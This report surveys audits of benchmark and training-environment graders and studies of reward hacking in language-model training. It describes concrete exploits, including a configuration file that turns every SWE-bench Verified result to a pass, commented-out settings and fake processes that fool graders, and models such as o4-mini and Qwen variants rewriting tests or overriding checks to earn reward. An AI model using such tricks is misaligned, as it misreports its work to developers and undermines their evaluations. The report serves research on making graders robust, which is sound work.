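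The lowest rate came from Open-SWE-Traces, which the chipmaker Nvidia released in October 2026. Rajan sampled 400 rewarded Python attempts from 229 repositories, obtained a clear comparison for 384, and confirmed 9 wrong fixes, or 2.3 percent. Nvidia's data may well be cleaner, but the review was also stricter about counting a patch as wrong, because two models had to call it wrong before it reached a final check. Including the patches that only one model called wrong would raise the rate to 4.4 percent. In two of the nine cases, the tests covered only unrelated changes from the same software update, so a patch that ignored the bug earned full reward.

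These rates come from attempts collected after the fact. If a model were trained against the same tests, a rate that started at a few percent could grow.

### Different estimates for the same benchmark

DeepSWE, a 2026 benchmark of hard programming tasks, shows how much the choice of method matters. Its makers tried to avoid weak tests, and at least three teams have since checked whether they succeeded.

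Yao and colleagues built a tool that re-examines every attempt that passed. A language model lists what the instruction requires, looks for requirements that the attempt may have missed, and writes new tests for them. The tool keeps a test only if the reference solution passes it, and a second model rejects tests that require more than the instruction does. Failing one of the remaining tests overturns a pass. Across five coding benchmarks, including DeepSWE, the tool overturned 1,545 of 4,487 passes, or 34.4 percent.

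*Veritas* (2026) describes a simpler way to check the tests, which is to remove one block of changes from the reference solution and see whether the incomplete version still earns full marks.

| Auditor | What they counted in DeepSWE | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rajan | Tasks that accepted a wrong patch from an attacker with one try blind and one try with the tests visible | 9 of 112 tasks (8.0%) |
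| *Veritas* | Tasks that gave full marks to an incomplete reference solution | 36 of 106 tasks (34.0%) |
| Yao and colleagues | Passing attempts that failed a new test | 43.5% of passing attempts |
| Rajan | Passing leaderboard patches that several models judged wrong | 12 of 1,344 patches (0.9%) |

Most of the large gap between the last two rows comes from different definitions of a wrong patch. Of the 1,344 patches that Rajan checked, 542 (40 percent) behaved differently from the reference on something the instruction states. This is close to the 43.5 percent that Yao and colleagues found, even though the two audits covered different models and attempts. Two reviewing models then agreed that 47 of Rajan's patches were wrong. A stricter review of those 47 confirmed 12 as wrong, found 20 harmless and left 15 undecided.

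The true rate probably lies between these extremes. Rajan presents 0.9 percent as a lower bound, and it leaves out every undecided case. Yao and colleagues overturn a pass for any real violation, however obscure. One of their examples is a patch that works unless a programmer assigns a list to a reordered copy of itself. Another is plainly a cheat, because the patch passed a test requiring a smaller compressed file by cutting a byte off the end, which corrupted the file. The figure in *Veritas* is also ambiguous, because a block of changes in the reference solution may do something that the instruction didn't require.

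Repairing a benchmark doesn't guarantee a low rate of flaws either. Rajan found exploits in 23 of 100 tasks sampled from SWE-Bench Pro V2, which Dan and colleagues had already repaired. One exploit, for a program that rewrites search queries, was a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Rates for command-line tasks vary widely. The same kind of attack succeeded on 2 of 62 tasks in the recent Terminal-Bench 4.1, while an earlier audit of nearly 2,000 terminal tasks, which Rajan cites, found about one in six hackable.

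### Flaws that affect every task at once

All of these attacks targeted the tests for individual tasks. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked the software that runs and scores the tasks. Their tool, BenchJack, has a coding agent search a benchmark's code for weaknesses and then build a working exploit. The exploit must use the benchmark's normal entry point and rely only on information and actions available to a model during a real attempt.

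BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, which cover coding, web browsing, desktop software and other work. On nine of the ten, its exploits earned nearly perfect scores without solving any tasks. Nine lines of code were enough for SWE-bench Verified, where a model can add a configuration file that the test program loads automatically and use it to change every result to a pass. The original SWE-Bench Pro grader had a similar weakness.

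This is why BenchJack could hack almost every task in SWE-bench Verified, while Rajan's attackers hacked 22 to 58 percent of a sample. Most of the flaws BenchJack found affect either one task or the entire benchmark, so the total of 219 is a poor measure of how serious the problem is. A single flaw in shared software can matter more than a hundred weak tests, but it is less likely to carry over to training. A lab that runs the same tasks on its own grading software will inherit the weak tests but may not be vulnerable to the configuration-file trick.

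The 59.4 percent figure in OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified was for tests that reject correct solutions, but Wang and colleagues cite the audit as evidence that flawed tests accept incorrect ones. They also report that a model called IQuest-Coder-V1 cheated on SWE-bench, getting about a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the version history.

### Audits outside coding

The broadest survey covers 34,285 tasks in 168 benchmarks. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had Claude Opus 4.7 read each task's instruction, environment and grader, and report anything that would make the task unsolvable. It found a major problem in 25.7 percent of the tasks. The rates were lowest in mathematics (13.2 percent) and coding (14.1 percent), and higher in tool use (20.6 percent), science (25.7 percent), professional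 work (38.4 percent) and medicine (41.5 percent).

People checked 56 of the major findings and fully confirmed 73 percent, or 91 percent including partial matches. So some of the 25.7 percent are false alarms. But the model also missed some problems when it couldn't read records of real attempts, since it usually found more with them. The ranking of fields seems more reliable than the exact rates. Auditors have focused mostly on coding and mathematics, which may have the fewest faults.

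Science tasks have a simpler format than coding tasks. Each has a question, a reference answer and a program or model that compares answers. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review six benchmarks of this kind. One set contained 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions written by experts. The grader had rejected every answer from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 98 of them. The physicists attributed 86 of these cases to the question or its reference answer, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. Even if all the other questions are sound, about 43 percent of the 202 are flawed.

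The physicists reviewed all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter physics, so the result doesn't depend on which questions a model failed. They repaired 29 and discarded one. The flawed questions typically had an incorrect reference answer or left out an assumption needed to reach a unique answer. Specialists had written the questions, so expertise alone doesn't prevent such errors. Ansari and colleagues also cite an audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which concluded that about 30 percent of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam are likely wrong.

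In PHYBench, a benchmark of physics exercises, the grader rejected correct answers to 40 of the 56 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed. In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the reference answer was √6P/18. These are equal, but the grader compared how the formulas were written and gave no credit.

Programs that check mathematical answers in benchmarks often supply the reward in training too, where their errors can leave correct answers unrewarded. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) gave the same correct answers to four widely used checkers. The best accepted 95.2 percent of them and the worst 53.8 percent.

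Reference answers in training data can also be wrong. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on training a model to answer advanced science and mathematics questions, describes incorrect answer keys in the dataset. The developers had another model attempt every question and kept those where it reached the listed answer. The model succeeded on the first try for about 80 percent of the questions, and within four more tries for another 8 percent. The remaining 12 percent isn't an error rate, because it must include hard questions as well as wrong keys.

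The best evidence on website and desktop software tasks concerns false rejects. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models judged each attempt, and people reviewed all their disagreements and a sample of the rest. The benchmark's verdict was wrong in 15.3 percent of cases. In 10.7 percent, the agent had completed the task but the grader hadn't recognised it. In another 4.7 percent, the task was impossible, such as a request for the battery level on a simulated computer with no battery.

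The causes differed between benchmarks. In AssistantBench, which uses the live web, 5 of 23 failures were due to obstacles like broken search engines and tests meant to block bots. WorkArena had no wrong verdicts among its 24 failures. But Dong and colleagues didn't check any attempts that had passed, so they couldn't have found wrong work that the grader accepted. Abrich had found that WorkArena's form grader accepts unwanted changes.

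Some audits have looked for both errors. In Agents' Last Exam, whose tasks include analysing gene activity, *Veritas* confirmed defects in 27 of 82 graders by running counterexamples. One grader was supposed to penalise a model for listing the wrong genes, but a mistake in its formula removed the penalty. In MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, a single language model grades all the tasks. It changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks when given exactly the same input again, and on 47 it rejected a correct answer that was worded differently.

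Other scientific graders have been more reliable. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's creators confirmed, and some of them made tasks unsolvable. But when Rajan had an AI agent attack 61 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science for up to an hour each, it never succeeded. Rajan also corrupted the correct outputs for 40 of these tasks, for instance by adding noise or shuffling rows. Thirty-five of the 40 graders rejected every output that was clearly wrong. One of the other five gave full reward to a table missing its key values, because it checked only the number of rows and the lowest value.

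### Environments that outsiders can't check

Nobody outside the labs and their suppliers can measure how many private training tasks are flawed. The public training sets are the closest substitute, but they consist mostly of bug fixes in open-source Python projects. Vendors also sell office-work tasks, and there is no public estimate of how often the rewarded work in those is wrong.

Labs do have the necessary data. The developers of *Avalon-M1* checked between 10,000 and 100,000 attempts every one to three days across their training environments, and rebuilt the output of the highest-scoring attempts to see what it actually did. An outsider would need the same access to attempts, along with the graders and a random sample of tasks. Exclusive contracts make such access unlikely, and a vendor that published its own error rate would give customers a reason to pay less. Even a published rate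 would be hard to interpret without knowing which attacker the vendor used and what it counted as an error.

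## Does building environments quickly make flaws more common?

The audit in *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives little support to the assumption, common in the industry, that building quickly makes flaws more common. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues do write that a growing market pushes builders to ship tasks quickly, often before anyone has tried to attack the graders. But attackers found exploits in 17.5 percent of the tasks in a collection that AI models had generated in bulk, and in 15.7 percent of those in a collection that people had written one by one and then reviewed. A later paper by some of the same people puts the rate for the human-written collection at 53 percent. The two collections differ in much more than how quickly they were built, so these figures can't isolate the effect of speed.

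### Bulk building by contractors

A vendor that needs several hundred tasks in a few weeks has to hire many experts at once, and most of them have never built a training task. One researcher at a newer AI lab told Barber and Denain that paying contractors doesn't ensure they care about the result, and worried about contractors who have a language model do the work. A lab buys an expert's tasks to get knowledge its models lack, so a task written by a model is worth much less, and a lab that doesn't know a model wrote it may trust it more than it should.

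Environments are hard to check. Reading a task can show whether the instruction is clear, but to find out whether the grader accepts incorrect solutions, a reviewer has to come up with some and test them. One founder said this takes many rounds.

Website copies seem to suffer most from haste. A lab researcher told Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful", meaning that builders let a language model write the site's code and barely look at it. The researcher blamed this for many useless environments. These are impressions, and some interviewees sell environments that compete with the bad ones. Nobody has published a defect rate for contractors' work at different speeds.

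### Bulk building from old bug fixes

Automated pipelines are easier to study because some of their builders publish what they discard. In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) built 32,079 training tasks in 20 programming languages, starting from public GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code.

| Filter | Pull requests left | Share surviving the filter |
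|---|---|---|
| None | 29,511,758 | |
| The change includes tests | 8,593,722 | 29% |
| It resolves an issue that someone reported | 805,598 | 9% |
| The repository is active enough to be worth setting up | 583,809 | 72% |
| The software runs, and the fix makes at least one failing test pass | 41,349 | 7% |
| Three LLM judges find the issue clear | 33,049 | 80% |
| Three repeated runs give the same test results | 32,079 | 97% |

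After the initial selection, the pipeline loses the most candidates when it tries to run the software. An AI agent gets one session per repository to explore it, install what it needs and get the tests running, reading the error messages and trying again when something fails. The pipeline then runs the tests without the developer's fix and again with it. About four in five repositories yield nothing.

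In a trial on 103 repositories, allowing ten sessions instead of one raised the success rate of the best set-up from 27 to 63 percent. Badertdinov and colleagues settled for one because they wanted the most tasks for their money. This haste loses some tasks, but it doesn't necessarily make the remaining ones worse, since a program can detect a failed installation.

Discarding candidates is also cheap. The installation agent's model time cost about 9 cents per repository, or $1,900 in total, and the builds took about 26,400 machine-hours. Each task they kept therefore took roughly 6 cents and 50 machine-minutes. A vendor that has paid an expert hundreds of dollars for a task has more reason to keep it if its quality is doubtful.

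The filter for unclear issues is weaker because it depends on judgement. Badertdinov and colleagues tested the judges' prompt against developers' ratings of issues in SWE-bench Verified. A single judge flagged only 10 percent of the issues that developers had rated as vague, although 83 percent of the issues it flagged were among them. But the developers' ratings were probably too strict. The pipeline also drops an issue if any of its three judges objects, so it should catch more than one judge does. Many vague instructions probably still get through.

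Some known faults stay in the collection on purpose. After running seven models on 300 tasks, Badertdinov and colleagues found instructions that relied on outside web pages and tests that required unstated names. They had a model label such tasks so that users could remove them. The labels seem useful, since Google's Gemini solved 34 percent of a sample of clean tasks within three tries but only 4 percent of labelled tasks with a similar mix of languages and change sizes.

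The same pipeline offers the clearest example of quality falling as volume grows. To get more than 120,000 additional tasks, Badertdinov and colleagues dropped the requirement that a pull request resolve a reported issue. Without an issue to use as the instruction, they had a language model write one from the developer's description and the fix. When they tested this method on 509 pull requests from SWE-Bench Pro, an LLM judge found that 23 percent of the instructions gave away some detail of the solution, and 2.4 percent gave away the solution outright. They release the additional tasks separately and recommend less confidence in them.

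### Bulk building from a seed idea

Command-line work, such as configuring a server or recovering a file, rarely produces a bug report with matching tests, so a builder has to invent the whole task. *SETA* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents did this for 4,567 training tasks.

The seeds are mostly questions from sites like Stack Overflow, where programmers help each other and vote on the answers. In one, someone asked how to turn a line of text into a date object in the programming language Java. An agent read the question, its accepted answer and three linked questions, including one about how Java numbers the months from zero. It then drafted a task about a program that summarises an event log by month. The program crashes when it reads a date, and once that is fixed, it can still get the months wrong.

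A second agent turned the draft into a complete task with a container, an instruction, and a reference solution and tests that it wrote itself. The pipeline then required every test to fail in the untouched container and pass after the reference solution had run.

For that reason, Shen and colleagues added a later check. When the models they tried failed every attempt at a task, another agent read the tests, the instruction and the records of the attempts, and decided whether the task was hard or badly designed. The agent rejected 94 tasks, about 2 percent. About 1,300 tasks in the final collection were made by an agent that changed the difficulty or subject of earlier ones.

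Other generators differ in what they start from or how they check the finished tasks. In *Endless Terminals* (2026), a model invents tasks without a human source, and the pipeline keeps those that a strong model can solve. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, describes an agent that builds tasks from web pages and revises each one until it passes automated checks. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) uses recordings of agents to reconstruct the files they were working on, then writes new tasks around those files.

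At least one leading developer depends on this approach. In *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) say that building all the environments DeepSeek needs by hand is impractical. In one week in early 2026, DeepSeek's systems served about 156,000 different workspaces (the sets of files for individual tasks) for training and evaluation. At $200 each, the low end of the usual range for a task, that many would cost about $31 million.

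DeepSeek's agents set up a container or virtual machine, then save a snapshot that training can reuse. These agents use separate accounts from the models in training, and the system deletes leftover files, which might contain reference answers, before saving the snapshot. An internal platform checks the quality of each environment, but Huang and colleagues don't report how many fail.

These checks are good at detecting tasks that don't work at all, but much worse at detecting graders that accept wrong work. Running the reference solution shows that one correct attempt passes, and running an empty attempt shows that doing nothing fails. Neither shows much about whether the grader would reject an attempt that does a little and fakes the rest. In *Terminal Wrench*, 62 percent of the successful exploits were programs that passed the tests without any real logic. Requiring a strong model to solve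 the task doesn't exclude weak graders either, since the model may have passed by exploiting the grader.

### Exploits in generated and handwritten tasks

Bercovich and colleagues audited five public collections of command-line tasks. One was the January 2026 release of SETA, with 1,376 generated tasks. The others were the original Terminal-Bench, its successor Terminal-Bench 2.0, the larger Terminal-Bench-Pro, and a development set from the OpenThoughts project.

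Three models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, were told to pass each task without doing the work. They could see the task's instruction but not the grader's code. Across more than 40,000 attempts, an LLM judge found at least one apparent exploit in 395 tasks. A second, more thorough round confirmed 331 of them.

The rates were 15.5 percent for the original Terminal-Bench, 15.7 percent for version 2.0, 24.0 percent for Pro, 12.9 percent for OpenThoughts and 17.5 percent for SETA. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, so given sampling error, its true rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 25 percent and may be no different from SETA's.

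Two later papers count the results differently. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 hackable tasks in 1,968, or 16 percent. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports 409 in 1,860, or 22 percent. The totals differ because 108 tasks appear in two collections, and the larger total counts them twice. Zhong, Segal and colleagues removed duplicates from the 323 hackable tasks but not from the total, so their rate should be 17.4 percent (323 of 1,860).

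The table gives the share of hackable tasks in each paper, with duplicates removed.

| Paper | SETA (1,376 tasks) | The four other collections (484 tasks) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone (89 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues | 241 (17.5%) | 90 (18.6%) | 14 (15.7%) |
| Zhong and colleagues | 238 (17.3%) | 85 (17.6%) | 13 (14.6%) |
| Zeng and colleagues | 238 (17.3%) | 171 (35.3%) | 47 (52.8%) |

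The jump in the last row is hard to explain. Zeng and colleagues list the same three attackers and the same 3,632 successful exploits as the earlier papers, so the increase can't come from stronger attacks. The count for SETA is the same as in Zhong and colleagues' paper, while the count for the other collections doubled. Zeng and colleagues may have changed how they assign exploits to tasks, but they give no reason for the increase. The lower figures seem safer for now, because Bercovich and colleagues published a breakdown by collection along with the tasks and exploits.

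In all three counts, SETA's rate is similar to or lower than those of the other collections. This is surprising given how much care went into Terminal-Bench 2.0. People wrote all 89 of its tasks by hand, according to Inspect Evals' *Terminal-Bench 2.0* page. Before release, its makers also had an AI agent attack the tasks, and people read the agent's attempts. Even so, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) reports that version 2.1 revised 28 of the 89 tasks after a review by users.

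### What else differs between the collections

Task difficulty could distort the comparison in either direction. A model told to cheat on an easy task may just solve it, and the audit then records no exploit even if the grader is weak. In the second round, a quarter of the passing attempts were honest solutions, most of them from Opus 4.6. A harder task often has a more complicated result, which is harder to check.

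The type of work also affects how common flaws are. System administration is the largest category in the July version of SETA, at 36 percent. Graders for this work often check for a setting in a file because that is easier than testing whether the setting takes effect. In one audited task, a service had to wait for a disk to become available. The attacker added the required line as a comment, which the computer ignores, and the grader found the text and accepted it. Another SETA task asked for a virtual display with three screen sizes. The attackers passed it with fake software packages, with a fake process, and with a script that only printed the three sizes. A human author working slowly could easily have made the same mistakes in these graders.

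The effort spent on attacks may also have varied between collections. The first round averaged about 20 attempts per task, but Bercovich and colleagues don't give an average for each collection. The choice of attacker also makes a large difference. Zeng and colleagues gave three models three tries at each of 102 tasks from Terminal-Bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked 37 percent of them, GPT-5.6 Sol 69 percent and Claude Opus 5 87 percent. These rates don't measure how common flaws are, because Zeng and colleagues chose tasks that a weaker model could already hack.

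The same three models hacked between 89 and 99 percent of 155 SETA tasks. Flaws in generated tasks may therefore be easier to find, which would matter in training even if such tasks are no more likely to be flawed. But the SETA tasks came from the *Terminal Wrench* list, which Gemini 3.1 Pro had helped compile, so the two groups aren't really comparable.

Results from coding tasks don't answer the question either. OpenAI reported higher flaw rates for two benchmarks that people had screened or edited than Rajan did for automatically built training sets, but the rates aren't directly comparable because OpenAI counted faulty tasks and Rajan counted wrong attempts that passed.

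None of these studies compares tasks of the same type and difficulty from fast and slow builders under equally strong attacks. The available comparisons suggest that writing a task by hand is unlikely to protect it from exploits by itself. Speed could still cause flaws, because a builder who works quickly can skip checks that a slower one would make. Repeatedly attacking and repairing a task may matter more than who wrote it. Rajan's attackers rarely succeeded on Terminal-Bench 4.1, a recent version of the same benchmark, though this was a different audit with different attackers.

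### When the builder and the reviewer make the same mistake

When tasks are built in bulk, the same mistake can recur across many of them, which a defect rate doesn't show. The *SWE-rebench V2* pipeline works out how to install and test each repository once, then reuses the procedure for every task from that repository, about nine on average. It also reuses the program that reads the test results. An error in either can affect all of that repository's tasks. When an agent makes a new SETA task by varying an old one, the new task may also inherit a weak test.

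A language model reviewing its own work may miss such errors because it shares the assumption that caused them. Shen and colleagues found this in SETA, where an agent writing a task would assume some convention, such as a file name or format, and leave it out of the instruction. The agent's tests required the convention and its reference solution followed it, so the task passed both automated checks. Only other attempts at the task could reveal the problem.

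Suppose that 100 of 1,000 tasks are faulty because each relies on an unstated assumption, and that a reviewer catches 80 percent of the assumptions it doesn't share. A reviewer that shares none of them leaves 20 faulty tasks, and a second, equally independent reviewer leaves 4. If both reviewers come from the builder's model family and share the same half of these assumptions, the first leaves 60 faulty tasks and the second leaves 52. More reviews of the same kind could remove at most 2 more, because these reviewers miss the 50 tasks whose assumptions they share.

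Using different model families should reduce the overlap in their mistakes, and Badertdinov and colleagues take their three judges from three AI developers. But some overlap will remain, since Gupta and Joshi's review suggests that even large panels of judges share many mistakes. Evidence that doesn't come from models is more independent. The tests in *SWE-rebench V2* come from the programmers who fixed the bugs, and SETA's seeds come from questions that people had already answered, although a model wrote SETA's tests.

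The model in training can also share the builder's assumptions. SETA's final check examines only tasks that every attempt has failed. If a task's tests enforce an unstated requirement and the models attempting it make the same assumption as the builder, some will pass and the check will skip the task. This does little harm to those models, but a model from another family would lose reward for correct work. Weak tests are a greater concern, because a builder that doesn't think of a shortcut won't test for it, and a model in training has many more chances to find it.

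Contractors who secretly use language models make these flaws harder to manage. A lab might buy tasks from an accountant to check its models' accounting against an expert's judgment. If a model wrote the tasks and another model reviews them, the lab doesn't get the human judgment it paid for, and its records will wrongly list an expert as the author of the answer key.

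## What does a model learn from a flawed grader?

The effect of a grading error depends mainly on whether the model can cause it. If errors are random, correct work still gets more reward on average than incorrect work, so training usually still improves the model, but more slowly. If a particular action makes the grader accept incorrect work, training makes that action more common, and it can replace real attempts at the task within a few hundred training steps.

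Nearly all the evidence comes from training experiments on open models, mostly small ones. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from Alibaba's Qwen family, and most used mathematics problems. As of September 2026, Gupta and Joshi had found no study of how grading errors affect training on long tasks that involve tool use, the kind labs increasingly buy.

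### Errors that strike at random

Suppose a grader accepts incorrect work with probability a and rejects correct work with probability b, however the model produced it. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct. Correct attempts contribute p(1 − b) to the expected reward and incorrect ones contribute (1 − p)a, which add up to:

expected reward = a + p(1 − a − b)

As long as a + b is below 1, a model that succeeds more often receives more reward on average. The grader in the earlier example wrongly accepts 5 percent of failures and wrongly rejects 10 percent of successes, so the average reward is 0.05 + 0.85p. A model that solves the task 10 percent of the time receives an average of 0.135 per attempt, and one that solves it 20 percent of the time receives 0.22. A correct attempt is 18 times as likely to be rewarded as an incorrect one, so training favours correct work even though many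 of the rewarded attempts are incorrect.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for GRPO, the algorithm that compares each attempt with its group's average. They write J for 1 − a − b and find that p changes, on average, at the rate:

η × (J ÷ σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η sets the size of each adjustment and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. p rises towards 1 if J is positive, stays where it is on average if J is zero, and falls towards 0 if J is negative. On this account, random errors change how fast a model learns but not the level it finally reaches. But if developers add a penalty for straying from the original model, as many do, random errors can lower that level too.

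Rad and colleagues checked the prediction by training a small Qwen model to write Python while flipping some of the test results at random. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But training runs have a fixed length, so slower learning lowers the final accuracy even when J is positive. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 20.8 percent without errors. With J at 0.3, it reached 16.0 percent when most of the errors were false rejects and 14.6 percent when most were false accepts. False accepts probably lower accuracy more because they have more chances to occur on hard tasks.

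Some models tolerate far more noise than others. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi review, a larger Qwen model still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, when the rewards were reversed on 40 percent of the questions. With all the rewards correct, it reached 75.9 percent. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, collapsed when the rewards were reversed on only 30 percent of the questions, although J was still 0.4.

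The Qwen results may make noise look more harmless than it is. In another experiment in the review, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards and 29.1 points from correct ones. Llama models and the open model OLMo2 gained little from random rewards or got worse. Researchers disagree about why, but the Qwen model may have already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for more than half of the problems, while a Llama model could do so for under 4 percent.

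### Errors tied to particular questions

A wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time, so its errors aren't random noise. It also doesn't teach the model a trick that works on other tasks. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers the model itself had given. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10 percent of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The losses grew steadily with the share of wrong references, without the sudden collapse that an exploit can cause.

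False rejects mostly remove useful examples. In one comparison in the review, a model trained with an ordinary rule-based mathematics checker averaged 51.8 percent, and one trained with a second model correcting the checker's false rejects averaged 54.5 percent. The gain from a better checker is sometimes even smaller, as when replacing a common checker with one far more accurate on a fixed set of answers added only 0.8 points.

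A model can also learn to avoid a false reject. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes arithmetic training with a checker that rejected correct answers because of their language. A Qwen model switched to answering in Chinese and kept learning after a delay. The switch did little harm to its arithmetic, but a developer who wanted answers in English would have trained the model not to give them.

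### Errors the model can cause

The formula for expected reward assumes that *a* stays the same whatever the model does, and an exploit breaks that assumption. Suppose a model works honestly in 95 percent of its attempts at a hard task and succeeds in 5 percent of those attempts. In the remaining 5 percent of its attempts, it uses an exploit that always earns the reward. The average reward is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0975.

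An attempt that uses the exploit scores 1, which is 0.9025 above the overall average. Honest attempts score 0.05 on average, which is 0.0475 below the overall average. Training therefore makes the exploit more likely and honest work less likely. Honest attempts that succeed also get +0.9025, but there are too few of them to offset the ones that fail.

This grader rejects no correct work and initially accepts only about 5 percent of incorrect work, so J is about 0.95. Random errors at that rate would hardly matter. But once the exploit has spread to half of the attempts, the same grader accepts 51 percent of incorrect work, even though its code has not changed. An error rate measured before training can therefore be a poor predictor of the rate at the end.

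The exploit's advantage over the average reward also depends on how often honest attempts succeed. If they succeeded 90 percent of the time, the average reward would be 0.905, and the exploit's reward would be only 0.095 higher. If the tests rejected every correct solution, the exploit would be the only way to get any reward. Overly strict tests can therefore make a loophole in the same task more damaging.

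The experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* fit this calculation. The grader for some arithmetic tasks accepted any answer that contained a trigger. Gupta and Joshi report that the model reached 85.6 percent accuracy with a correct grader. Accuracy fell to 0.6 percent when the word "python" always earned the reward, and levelled off at 64.3 percent when the trigger was opening with "Certainly". The researchers then made the "python" trigger less reliable. When it worked 80 percent of the time, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse. At 50 percent, the model stopped using it and learned almost as well as with a correct grader, presumably because doing the arithmetic earned more reward.

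Graders that nobody deliberately broke can produce the same collapse. Gupta and Joshi describe ten runs in which an LLM judge graded math answers. Five of them collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted, and the pattern was set within about 170 steps. The other five, which differed only in their random choices, did not collapse. In another experiment with a weak judge, 94 percent of the model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:".

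The damage can also be gradual. In the rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the judge credited a model trained on medical questions with meeting more and more criteria. With a weak judge, the share of these newly credited criteria that the answer didn't meet rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. The share didn't rise this way with a stronger judge, though the rubric still had the gaps described earlier.

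### How a rare exploit becomes common

To study exploits properly, researchers need to know both the reward a model earned and whether it solved the task. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents an environment where both are easy to compute. The model has to combine a list of numbers into an expression that equals a target. It gets one file with the problem and another with the test, and it can edit both. An attempt counts as hacking if the test passes but the expression doesn't solve the original problem.

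Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone. Two, both Qwen models, learned to hack. The other six got better at the arithmetic, even though the loophole was open to them throughout.

Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the six models that hadn't hacked on a stronger model's solutions, as developers often do before reinforcement learning. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. In about 1.2 percent of these, o4-mini had cheated, for instance by rewriting the test so that it always passed.

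After fine-tuning, the models almost never hacked. But during reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B began to hack within 100 steps, and in the final evaluation they hacked in over 96 percent of attempts. Their ability to solve the real problem fell as hacking increased. Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked, and smaller models did so less than 20 percent of the time. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, hacking stayed near zero, and the model ended up solving about 78 percent of the problems, more than with any other countermeasure they tried.

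The examples also affected how a model cheated. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B almost always overrode the test, as o4-mini had done. A smaller Qwen model that learned to hack without examples instead changed the target number to one it could reach.

These results are relevant to the public data used to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B. Rajan audited it and found that about 6.5 percent of the trajectories contained wrong fixes. That is a larger share than in *Countdown-Code*, but many of the wrong fixes are unrelated mistakes that happened to pass, so they may not teach one trick the way repeated examples of rewriting a test do. Nobody has measured whether reinforcement learning would amplify these mistakes.

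Chance also affects when exploits become common during training. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) records 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems with two known loopholes. It defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the attempts involved hacking. Models that hacked more often before training didn't always reach that point sooner, and the onset varied even between runs with identical settings.

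Sampling probably explains some of this variation. If a model uses an exploit once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 98 percent chance of not including it, and a group of 64 has a 94 percent chance. Training can't reinforce an action that never occurs, so the exploit takes hold much earlier in some runs than in others. Consistent with this, Deng and colleagues found that larger groups made hacking start sooner, as did putting easy problems before hard ones.

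Despite the randomness, Deng and colleagues could predict the typical onset of hacking fairly well. Their simulator tracks the chance that an attempt at each problem will be correct, a hack or something else. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the training of a 4-billion-parameter model under eight sets of conditions. Its estimate of the median onset was off by 11.3 percent, compared with 23.5 percent for estimates from five real runs under the same conditions. They also used the simulator to reorder the training problems, which let the model train for 96.6 percent longer before hacking took over.

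The predictions still require earlier runs on the same pool of problems and a detector that recognises the hack, so they can help a lab delay a known exploit but not discover an unknown one.

### Experiments in which little happened

The experiments so far gave models an exploit that worked on every task or a judge that was easy to fool. Weak tests, by contrast, usually accept different incorrect programs on different tasks, and many of those programs are honest mistakes.

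In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) examined whether training on such tests does harm, using 250 short Python exercises from MBPP, a public benchmark that developers also use for training. One group of models trained with the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other with about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise. Everything else was the same, and Zhang registered the main analysis before running the experiment.

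After 400 steps, the models trained with more tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher on 292 new problems. The 95 percent upper bound for the difference was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. But the weak tests inflated the training score by 8.37 points, so a developer watching that score would have thought the model was doing much better than it was.

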